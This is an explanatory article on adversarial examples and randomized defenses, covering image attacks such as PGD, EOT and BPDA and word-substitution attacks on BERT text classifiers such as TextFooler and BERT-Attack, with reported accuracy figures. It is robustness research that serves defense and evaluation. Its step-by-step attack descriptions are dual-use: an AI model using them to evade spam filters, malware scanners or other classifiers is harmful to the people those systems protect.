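# Randomization as a defense against adversarial examples, from image classifiers to text

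## What adversarial examples are, in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer where a person would still give the original one. Someone might change a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, or replace a few words in a film review with synonyms. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have since produced it in systems that handle speech, text and computer files. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists cases where people have a motive to exploit it, including spammers who want junk email to pass as ordinary mail and malware writers who want a virus scanner to let their programs through.

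In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to answer them correctly. Other defenses add randomness when the model makes a prediction. The defender resizes an image by a random amount, adds noise to it, or takes a vote among the model's predictions on many noisy copies. Researchers developed these methods for images and then tried to adapt them to text, where noise means changing, hiding or deleting words.

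### Attacking an image classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each possible label, with the scores adding up to 1. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. For an image, x is a list of brightness values. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research, has ten labels, such as "ship" and "frog". Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x consists of 3,072 numbers.

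The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an input x whose true label is y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the classifier's score for y, which is near 0 when that score is near 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights against the gradient to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input along the gradient to raise it.

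This turns the attack into an optimization problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as follows:

maximize L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ in S

Here S is the set of changes open to the attacker. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) recounts that Szegedy's group instead looked for the nearest image to which the classifier gives a chosen wrong label. Most tests of defenses now fix a limit on the size of the change in advance, called the perturbation budget, and check whether the attacker can succeed within it. Carlini and colleagues define an altered input x′ as a valid adversarial example if its distance from x is at most some small number ε and the classifier gets it wrong. This assumes that so small a change cannot alter the true class. Without a budget, the attacker could paint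 a frog over the ship, and a classifier that stopped labeling the image "ship" would not be making a mistake.

Two distances are common for images. The maximum-change budget, or ℓ∞, limits how far any single colour value may move. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the standard budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, meaning each value may go up or down by at most 8 steps. Some papers write this as 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean budget, or ℓ2, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can spread the change evenly or concentrate it in one place. A common Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is enough to move all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps each, or a single value by half the range. Moving every value by the full 8 steps gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, well over that budget.

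Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why a change of 8 steps out of 255 can matter. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about 96 times m. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, typically under 2 times m if the weights are of similar size, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to work. They based an attack on this, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every value by ε in the direction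 that raises the loss.

A single large step can overshoot, since the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers, takes many small steps instead. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget. A colour value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128; suppose it starts at 117.
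2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by 2 steps, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative. The value of 117 becomes 119.
4. Project back into the budget: pull any value that has left its permitted range back to the edge. If the slope stays positive, our value reaches 129 on the sixth move and goes back to 128.
5. Repeat from the second step, 20 times in their hardest test.

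Each round computes x⁺ = Π(x + α·sign(∇L(x, y))), where α is the step size, ∇L the gradient with respect to the input, and Π the projection. For a Euclidean budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shrinks the total change if it exceeds the budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated testing tool that still uses the same budget and step size by default, with 100 rounds.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker with access only to gradients would rarely do much better, though they conceded that isolated, more damaging points might exist.

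Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the percentage it still labels correctly after a particular attack has tried to change each answer. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures both for CIFAR-10 classifiers at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using an ensemble of four attacks called AutoAttack. An ordinarily trained network there has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an accuracy under attack of 0.0%. The top entry in April 2026 had 93.68% and 73.71%, respectively. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's adversarially trained models at this budget have a clean accuracy about 7.6 points lower, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

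A model's accuracy under attack depends on the attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of a version of this network to 44.04%. Each figure under attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, so a high figure may mean that the defense is strong or just that the attack was weak.

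### Attacking a text classifier

A language model works on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and the target of many text attacks, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Common words are single tokens, and rare words are split into several. The network then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (768 in BERT's standard version) learned in training. Words used in similar ways tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions.

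An attacker cannot change a word by 8 steps out of 255, as with a pixel value, so the budget usually limits the share of words that may change. Often the changed text must also reach a minimum score for similarity of meaning, which another model computes imperfectly. For example, a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative should label this sentence negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Replacing "estranged from" with "faithful to" might well change the classifier's answer, but it would not count as an adversarial example because it would change a person's answer too.

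*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack whose search method is typical of word-substitution attacks. The attacker needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. To rank the words by importance, the attacker first deletes each word separately, submits the shortened sentence, and records how far the score for "negative" drops. If the full sentence scores 0.95 and the sentence without "contrived" scores 0.60, then "contrived" has an importance of 0.35. A word whose removal changes the label gets a bonus. A twelve-word sentence takes thirteen queries, including one for the full sentence. The attacker then removes function words such as "the" from the list and sorts the rest by importance.

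TextFooler then replaces words one at a time, starting from the top of the list. For each word, it collects up to 50 others with similar embeddings, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that would change the sentence's meaning too much. It submits the sentence to the classifier with each remaining candidate in place. If any candidates flip the prediction, it keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowered the score the most and moves on to the next word. In the review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" flipped the classifier's prediction.

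On short film reviews of about 20 words, TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using 166 queries per review on average. Much of that drop depends on the word ranking, since accuracy under attack was 68.3% when Jin and colleagues chose the words at random and changed nothing else. They also had people label a sample of original and altered film reviews, and the labels agreed 92% of the time, so a few of the successful attacks probably did change the text's meaning. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) judged most existing adversarial texts to be unnatural.

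*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps this outline but changes both steps slightly. It ranks words by masking each one instead of deleting it, and it takes candidate replacements from BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words and so can propose ones that fit the context. On longer film reviews, averaging 215 words, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% with 4.4% of the words changed and 454 queries. TextFooler cut accuracy to 13.6% on the same task but used 1,134 queries. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to propose the replacements, rewarding it when the target's score for the true label falls. On classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy dropped to about 2% within 20 queries per text. That count excludes the queries used to train the attacker. The replacements also need not be synonyms,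 and in one example a full stop becomes the letter "g".

Other attacks change individual characters or whole sentences. Character-level attacks such as DeepWordBug and TextBugger also rank the words by importance first, but then misspell the important ones, as *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) describes. Paraphrase attacks rewrite the sentence, for instance by translating it into another language and back, a method that *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) traces to work from 2018.

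### What the attacker knows

PGD is a white-box attack, because it needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. TextFooler is a query-based attack, which only submits inputs and reads the outputs. Text has white-box attacks too. HotFlip (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) uses a single gradient computation to estimate the effect of every possible one-letter change. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech".

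Query-based attackers have a harder time if the system returns only the winning label, because they can't see whether a change has lowered its score. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) presents an attack that works under this restriction, with limits on the share of words changed, the loss of similarity and the number of queries. It runs three existing attacks one after another on the same text, since each succeeds on some texts where the others fail. A defense tested against only one attack may therefore look better than it is. Comparisons between attacks should also account for how many words each one changes. The genetic search in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) lowers accuracy further than two rival attacks, but it typically changes almost twice as many words.

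A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues insist that it should assume the attacker knows the defense, following an old principle from cryptography that a system's design will not stay secret. An adaptive attack is one designed with that knowledge, and they consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. The defender may still keep some secrets, such as fresh random numbers for each prediction, if they are easy to replace and the attacker cannot work them out from queries. Accordingly, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give their white-box attacker the weights, the defense and the distribution of its random numbers, but not the numbers themselves.

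### Randomizing the prediction

A randomized defense uses that permitted secret. In the simplest version, random pre-processing, the defender draws a random transformation t for each input and returns f(t(x)) instead of f(x). For an image, t might shift the picture or add noise; for a text, it might swap some words for random synonyms. Other versions randomize something inside the network instead. Defenders hope the randomness will disrupt an adversarial change without altering the label of an ordinary image or sentence. PGD fits thousands of tiny adjustments to one fixed function, and TextFooler ranks words by differences between scores, so a gradient or ranking measured on one draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker can respond by optimizing the average outcome over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation. The defender can also run the classifier on many random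 copies of the input and return the most frequent answer. For some kinds of noise, this makes it possible to prove that no change within a given budget would alter the prediction.

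## Random resizing, padding and noise in front of an image classifier

In 2017, several groups proposed to protect image classifiers by randomly altering each image before classifying it. The attacks they tried mostly failed. In 2018, attacks that accounted for the randomness cut the accuracy of the best-known versions to 0%.

### Resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, worked with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, and with classifiers that take images of 299 by 299 pixels. Their defense draws fresh random numbers for every prediction and has two steps:

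1. Pick a whole number r from 299 to 330 and resize the image to r by r pixels.
2. Place the result at a random position in a square of 331 by 331 pixels, fill the rest with zeros, and pass the square to the classifier.

A resized image of side r can be placed in the square at 332 − r horizontal and 332 − r vertical positions, which gives 4 placements at r = 330 and 1,089 at r = 299. Adding up (332 − r)² over all 32 sizes gives 12,528 possible patterns for each image. The classifier needs no retraining, and the extra computation is negligible.

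Xie and colleagues expected this to work because attacks that take many small steps tend to overfit to the exact network and pixel alignment. Resizing or shifting the image might therefore destroy the structure of the perturbation. Single-step attacks such as the fast gradient sign method produce cruder perturbations, which survive the shift more often. Adversarial training already helped against single-step attacks, so the group recommended using both defenses together.

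They tested the idea on 5,000 photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, which sets clean accuracy without the defense at 100%. Random resizing and padding lowered it only slightly, to between 97.3% and 99.3%. For the attacks, they used the fast gradient sign method and two iterative methods that look for the smallest Euclidean change that flips the answer: DeepFool, and the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, usually called Carlini–Wagner. They also varied what the attacker knew. An unaware attacker worked against the bare network. A better-informed one attacked the network with a single fixed pattern in front of it, the unresized image in the middle of the square. The strongest attacked 21 fixed patterns at once, made up of five sizes placed in the corners and the centre. These are the accuracies for Inception-v3, one of the four networks:

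| Attack | No defense | Attacker unaware of the defense | Attack on 1 pattern | Attack on 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, budget 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| Fast gradient sign, budget 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The figures near 98% overstate the strength of the defence because of the attacks chosen. An attack that seeks the smallest sufficient change stops just past the point where the label flips, and almost any disturbance can flip it back. Enlarging attacked images by a single pixel, from 330 to 331 on each side, raised accuracy against Carlini–Wagner from 2.6% to 97.8%. Moving the pixels mattered more than recolouring them, as random changes of brightness gave only 34.5% accuracy against the version of the same attack designed without knowledge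 of the defence.

As the last column of the table shows, attacking 21 patterns instead of one cut accuracy against Carlini–Wagner by a third. Xie and colleagues wrote that an attack on all 12,528 patterns would be stronger still, but they called it "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. Their best combination, an adversarially trained network behind the random resizing and padding, was still 86.1% accurate against the 21-pattern version of Carlini–Wagner.

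They entered that combination in Google Brain's competition for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, averaging its predictions for each image over 30 random patterns. It came second of 107 defenses with a score of 0.924 out of 1, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. The score was an average over all submitted attacks, including weak ones, and the attackers could neither see nor query the defenses. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) also scored each defense against the attack that hurt it most. The resizing entry then scored 25.2% and the overall winner 11.8%. The entry in 24th place had the best worst-case score, 53.6%.

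### Crops, rebuilt images, pruned networks and noise

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried to remove the attacker's change from the image altogether. Three of their methods were random:

- **Cropping.** The defender cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarges each to full size and averages the predictions.
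- **Total-variation minimization.** The defender discards about half of the pixel values at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. The rebuilt image z minimizes D(z) + 0.03·TV(z), where D(z) measures how far z departs from the pixels that remain, and the total variation TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Fine speckle has a high total variation, so most of it disappears, and adversarial changes often look like fine speckle.
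- **Quilting.** The defender rebuilds the image from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a library of a million patches of clean photographs. For each position, the program finds the ten library patches most similar to the original and picks one at random. The finished picture contains no pixel that the attacker has touched.

Guo and colleagues trained networks on images transformed in these ways and then attacked them. Their attacker knew the network's weights but not that the images would be transformed first. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 41.1% with cropping, 48.4% with total-variation minimization and 30.5% with quilting. Clean accuracy was between 65% and 70%, compared with 76% for a network trained on untransformed images. In an easier test, where the attacker had access only to that network, 80 to 90% of the attacks failed against quilting.

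The group concluded that a strong transformation should be both random and hard to differentiate, meaning that an attacker can't easily compute slopes through it. They considered randomness especially important because the attacker would need a change that works on the whole distribution of images the defender might produce. One of their stated aims was a defense that holds up when the attacker knows about it, but they did not test that case and left attacks designed against their transformations to future work.

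Guneet Dhillon and colleagues put the randomness inside the network. Their 2018 method, stochastic activation pruning, randomly zeroes some of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The odds depend on each number's size, and the method scales up the remaining numbers to compensate. Athalye and colleagues point out that its original evaluation used only attacks that take a single step along the gradient.

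A simpler defense is to add random noise to the image. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) shifted every colour value by a random amount, up to a tenth of the full range in either direction. This is about 25 steps out of 255, several times the largest change a typical attack makes. Across nine attacks on ImageNet images that were not designed to account for the noise, average accuracy rose from 2.8% to 67.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 69.7% to 64%. Plain noise worked about as well against these attacks as the more elaborate noise filters tested in the same paper.

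### Why one random draw misleads the attacker

An attacker who runs PGD against a randomized classifier has to compute a gradient for a particular random draw. If the attacker uses the same resizing pattern for all 100 rounds, PGD will find a change that fools the network under that pattern, but the change may rely on details that no longer fool the network once the image moves by three pixels.

Drawing a new pattern in each round avoids this, but it makes the directions unreliable. Each gradient is the sum of a part that all patterns share and a part specific to the latest draw, and the specific part can be much larger. Under a maximum-change budget, PGD also keeps only the sign of each slope. Suppose the slope for one colour value averages +0.2 over all patterns, with a standard deviation of 1. If the slopes follow a bell curve, a single draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time, so the attacker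 moves that value in the wrong direction nearly as often as in the right one. Athalye and colleagues call such slopes stochastic gradients.

The remedy is to attack the average. Suppose that the defender uses transformations t₁ to t_N and picks them with probabilities p₁ to p_N. The attacker wants a high loss on average over the defender's draws, so the function to maximize is

F(x) = p₁·L(t₁(x), y) + … + p_N·L(t_N(x), y)

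The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and the probabilities are constants, so

∇F(x) = p₁·∇L(t₁(x), y) + … + p_N·∇L(t_N(x), y)

The right-hand side is the average of the individual gradients. With E for the average over the defender's draws, the result reads ∇E[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇L(t(x), y)]. It also holds for continuous randomness such as noise, under mild conditions, with an integral in place of the sum. The attacker therefore doesn't need a formula for the average loss. It is enough to draw n transformations, compute an ordinary gradient for each, and take the mean:

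∇F(x) ≈ (1/n)·[∇L(t₁(x), y) + … + ∇L(t_n(x), y)]

where t₁ to t_n are now n independent draws. This is expectation over transformation, or EOT. In each round of PGD, the attacker makes n fresh draws and uses the average of the n gradients in place of a single one. In the example with the slope of +0.2, averaging 30 draws lowers the chance of a wrong sign from 42% to about 14%, and averaging 100 draws lowers it to about 2%. Later work found that the averaging was often unnecessary, since many small steps with one fresh draw each can have much the same effect.

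All these gradients are taken with respect to the original image, so the attacker has to propagate them back through the transformation. This is easy for resizing and padding. Each pixel of the resized image is a weighted average of a few original pixels, so its gradient passes back to them with the same weights, and the added zeros don't depend on the image.

The derivation does not hold exactly for activation pruning, because the probability that an activation survives depends on its size, and therefore on the image. The exact gradient has an extra term for how these probabilities change with the image. Simple averaging omits that term, but the attack still worked.

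Athalye and three coauthors had introduced EOT in 2017, and others were using similar ideas. Sangxia Huang's entry in the NIPS competition, which averaged gradients over small random distortions of the image, placed second among the attacks that aimed for any wrong label. Huang wanted the changes to carry over to unknown classifiers, and the distortions helped. But Huang found that they sharply reduced the attack's success when it had to produce one particular wrong label, and left them out in that case.

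### Steps that have no useful slope

Some transformations can't be traced back in this way. If the defender rounds every colour value to one of eight levels, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Choosing the nearest patch from a library causes the same problem. Athalye and colleagues get around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation when computing the classifier's output, but replaces it with a similar smooth function when tracing the slopes back. Rounding, denoising and quilting all return an image close to the one they received, so the substitute can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The attacker then computes the gradient at the transformed image and applies it to the original.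 Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more rounds. The substitution must be limited to the backward pass, because using the smooth function in both directions worked much worse or not at all in their experiments. If the transformation is also random, the attacker combines BPDA with EOT.

### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, though none came with a proof. Seven depended on what the group called obfuscated gradients. These defenses made gradients random, missing, wrong, or too large or small to use, but did not remove the adversarial examples. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defenses were both forms of adversarial training, and the attacks could not push the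 accuracy of either below what had been claimed.

Random resizing and padding kept 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack in its original evaluation. EOT reduced that to 0.0% at a budget of 8/255, even under a strict definition of success. The attackers chose the wrong label in advance and counted an image as a success only if the classifier erred on all ten random draws.

EOT alone broke Guo's cropping defense. Breaking quilting and total-variation minimization took EOT and BPDA together, which reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to break activation pruning, once the attackers had fixed a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9% at half the usual budget and 0% at the full 8/255. It was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only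 if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs of obscured gradients that researchers can look for in their own results. One is that a single-step attack does better than an iterative one, which should be at least as strong. Xie's table shows this sign. Against 21 patterns, the single-step fast gradient sign method at 10/255 left an accuracy of 32.8%, while the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack left 62.9%. The comparison is loose because the two attacks had different budgets, but it was a reason to try a better iterative attack before trusting the defense.

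### Why thousands of patterns did not help

Xie and colleagues described the attacker's task as defeating 12,528 separate classifiers at once. These classifiers are all the same network applied to slightly enlarged and shifted versions of the same photograph, and they must agree on nearly every clean image for the defense to be useful. Defeating them all might well be hopeless if they had little in common, but a network that recognizes a penguin anywhere in the frame relies on features that move with the penguin, and an attacker can alter those features.

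The number of patterns also has little effect on how many draws the attacker needs to estimate the average. The error of an average over n independent draws is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by √n, a formula that doesn't include the total number of patterns. For the same reason, a poll of a large country needs hardly more respondents than a poll of a city. With 30 draws in each of 100 rounds, the attacker computes 3,000 gradients, while going through every pattern in every round would take about 1.25 million.

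The attack also works better when the attacker draws new patterns in every round, because there is then no fixed set to overfit to. Xie's strongest test used the same 21 patterns throughout, and Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to them. Its changes fooled the classifier under those 21 patterns but often failed under the others.

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) measure how similar two transformations are by comparing the gradients through them. Their measure, "gradient consensus", is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. They argue that a change made for one transformation is likely to work on another when this number is high, and that the usual random transformations leave it high. On this account, the attacker benefits from whatever the gradients share,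 and adding more transformations of the same kind does not reduce it. A flaw in the measure is that squaring removes the sign, so two exactly opposed gradients would also score 1, although they would cancel in the attacker's average.

Defenses built on similar ideas kept appearing, and some of their developers applied the 2018 attacks incompletely. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them, though most had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their developers. One was ME-Net, which drops a large share of an image's pixels at random and estimates the missing ones, much like Guo's total-variation method. Its developers had used BPDA to get gradients through the estimation step, but had handled the randomness only by repeating the whole attack from several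 starting points, which helps little if the gradient is unreliable at every step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack and measured an accuracy of 35% on CIFAR-10. When they averaged 40 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 15%. Even with the random step removed, they couldn't reduce the underlying network's accuracy below 10%, so part of the remaining accuracy came from training on damaged images.

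A second case, Mixup Inference, blends the input with other randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs. Its developers had run an ordinary attack several times and averaged the resulting changes to the image, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the complete blending procedure and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the undefended network's 42.5%. They concluded that combining several failed attacks is a poor substitute for stabilizing the gradient within a single attack.

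Randomness did make the attacker work harder. Sharad and colleagues ran EOT and BPDA against random cropping and two defenses based on pixel noise, using 100 ImageNet photographs and a wrong label chosen in advance for each. All three defenses failed. Without randomness, the attack needed fewer than 20 rounds to give the wrong label a score of 0.8, but 20 rounds against the randomized versions gave 0.6 at best. For one of the noise defenses, which also reduces the number of colour levels, reaching 0.6 took about 45 rounds with noise of up to a tenth of the colour range and about 140 with twice as much. The attacker also had to change the images more. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be enough protection where an attacker must work in real time or can make only a very small change. Athalye and colleagues had already objected to counting computation as protection, arguing that a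 defense is no more robust merely because it takes ten times as long to attack.

### The barrage of random transforms

In 2019, Edward Raff and colleagues published the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), an attempt to use far more randomness than earlier defenses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes it as a reply to EOT. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) counts ten groups of transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and changes of colour. For each image, the defender draws several transformations, applies them in a random order and randomizes the settings of each. Drawing five different items in order from a list of ten allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 sequences, before counting the settings.

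Raff's group did take the 2018 attacks into account. They tested BaRT against a combination of EOT and BPDA and reported ImageNet accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. For a while, BaRT seemed to be the exception among defenses of this type.

Many of BaRT's transformations are not differentiable, so the attack in the original evaluation used BPDA to approximate their gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found this approximation ineffective. The attack became stronger when it used the transformations' exact gradients, which showed that the original evaluation had been too optimistic. BPDA works best when a transformation returns nearly the same image it received, as light denoising does. It works less well for a swirl, which moves pixels to new places, and the errors can build up when several transformations are applied in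 sequence. BaRT's apparent strength therefore came partly from the difficulty of computing gradients, as Guo's had, and not only from the number of combinations.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, also from 2022, still counted BaRT among the few defenses that had held up against attacks tailored to them. However, the accuracy it cited on CIFAR-10 under a customized white-box attack was only 29%.

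Guesmi and Shafique reported lower figures in 2025, when they tested BaRT on four ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 4/255, half the standard one for CIFAR-10. With five random transformations per image, clean accuracy was between 50.8% and 74.1%. Accuracy fell to between 5.2% and 11.2% against PGD with EOT and BPDA, and to between 0% and 9.4% against an AutoAttack adapted in the same way. Even an ordinary PGD attack that took no account of BaRT reduced it to between 23% and 31%. Using ten transformations lowered clean accuracy by another 11 to 14 points, so adding still more isn't a practical fix. Guesmi and Shafique were promoting a competing defense and may not have configured BaRT as well as possible. But their attack used simple approximations of the gradients, and exact gradients might have lowered the figures further.

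Guesmi and Shafique's own defense, DRIFT, is meant to reduce what the gradients have in common. It replaces hand-picked transformations with four small filters in front of an existing classifier. They train the filters to preserve the correct labels while pushing the filters' gradients toward right angles with one another. On a ResNet-v2 classifier, DRIFT's accuracy was 84.7% on clean images and 53.8% against PGD with EOT. When they trained the filters without the terms that separate the gradients, accuracy against the same attack was 3.7%, although it was still 75.7% against attacks that ignored the filters. These results support their explanation of why averaging defeats the older defenses.

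It is less clear how far DRIFT itself can be trusted. Guesmi and Shafique highlight a higher figure, 60.2% against EOT combined with BPDA, but adding BPDA weakens the attack here. The filters are differentiable, so an attacker has no reason to replace their exact gradients with approximate ones, and 53.8% is the more relevant figure. With only four filters, the attacker can also compute the average exactly instead of estimating it from samples. The random choice of filter can then contribute little, so any protection must come mainly from the conflict between the four gradients and from the adversarial training of the filters.

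## What the randomness itself contributes to robustness

A randomized defense can work for reasons other than its randomness. Resizing or blurring a picture can spoil an adversarial change even if the defender does it the same way every time. Developers often retrain the network on transformed images, which changes how it reacts to small disturbances. Some defenses also average the predictions for many copies of the image. To find out how much the randomness adds, researchers have run attacks that don't average it out and have rerun the defenses with the random numbers fixed.

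### Many small steps in place of averaging

The attacks of 2018 and 2020 averaged many gradients in every round. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), reran several of them with the original code, but with a single random draw per round. They adjusted only the number and size of the steps. These are the results for three defenses from the 2018 case study:

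| Defense | Gradients computed, with averaging | Attack success | Gradients computed, one draw per round | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning (Dhillon) | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

They got similar results for two defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had broken with heavy averaging. Attack success fell only from 100% to 98.4% for one defense and 96.1% for the other.

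Small steps work because the errors cancel over the course of the attack. In the earlier example, a single draw has the right sign for the colour value 58% of the time. If the slope stays the same, about 580 of 1,000 steps go the right way and 420 the wrong way, for a net gain of nearly 160 steps, give or take about 30. With steps of 0.1/255, that is more than enough to move the value to the edge of an 8/255 budget. With steps of 2/255, the value would bounce between the two edges, and its final position would depend on the last few draws.

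A test on a very simple defense supports the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction and allowed the attacker 50 gradient computations. The attack succeeded on all images, whether it used 50 rounds with one random rotation each or ten rounds with five each. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, both versions succeeded on 99.0% of images.

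Averaging starts to help the attacker when there is much more randomness. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the colour range, an attack using 100 rounds of ten draws produced a chosen wrong label on 40.3% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 rounds of one draw. Gao and colleagues therefore don't want evaluators to drop EOT. They argue that most of the broken defenses never had enough randomness to stop a well-tuned ordinary attack, and that researchers who went straight to EOT gave the impression that ordinary attacks would have failed.

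### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

A network defended with more randomness must still recognize ordinary pictures, so developers usually retrain it on images that have gone through the defense. This teaches it to give the same answer whichever random transformation is applied, a property Gao and colleagues call invariance. A classifier F is fully invariant if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every transformation t the defender might draw and every input x. The transformation then never changes an answer, including the wrong answer to an adversarial example, so the defense has no effect.

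They work this out for a problem with a single number as input and two equally common classes. Values in the first class follow a bell curve centred on −1 and values in the second a bell curve centred on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Without a defense, the best rule is to answer "second class" for anything above 0. The attacker may move a value by up to 0.5. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the rule is right on Φ(1) = 84.1% of unaltered values. After the attack it is right on only Φ(0.5) = 69.1%, because it now fails on every value within 0.5 of the threshold. Of the values classified correctly before the attack, 69.1/84.1 = 82.2% are still classified correctly after it.

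The defense then goes through three stages:

1. **Noise.** The defender adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 to every input. The mean isn't zero because real transformations also shift images away from what the network has learned. The first class is now centred on 0, right at the old threshold, so half of it is misclassified. The second class is centred on 2 and mostly safe.
2. **Retraining.** The developers train the classifier on noisy values, which moves the threshold from 0 to 1, halfway between the new centres.
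3. **Majority vote.** The defender takes a vote over many noisy copies. With enough of them the noise cancels, and the vote gives the same answer as the original rule for every input.

Their formulas give these figures for a budget of 0.5:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
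| Noise | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

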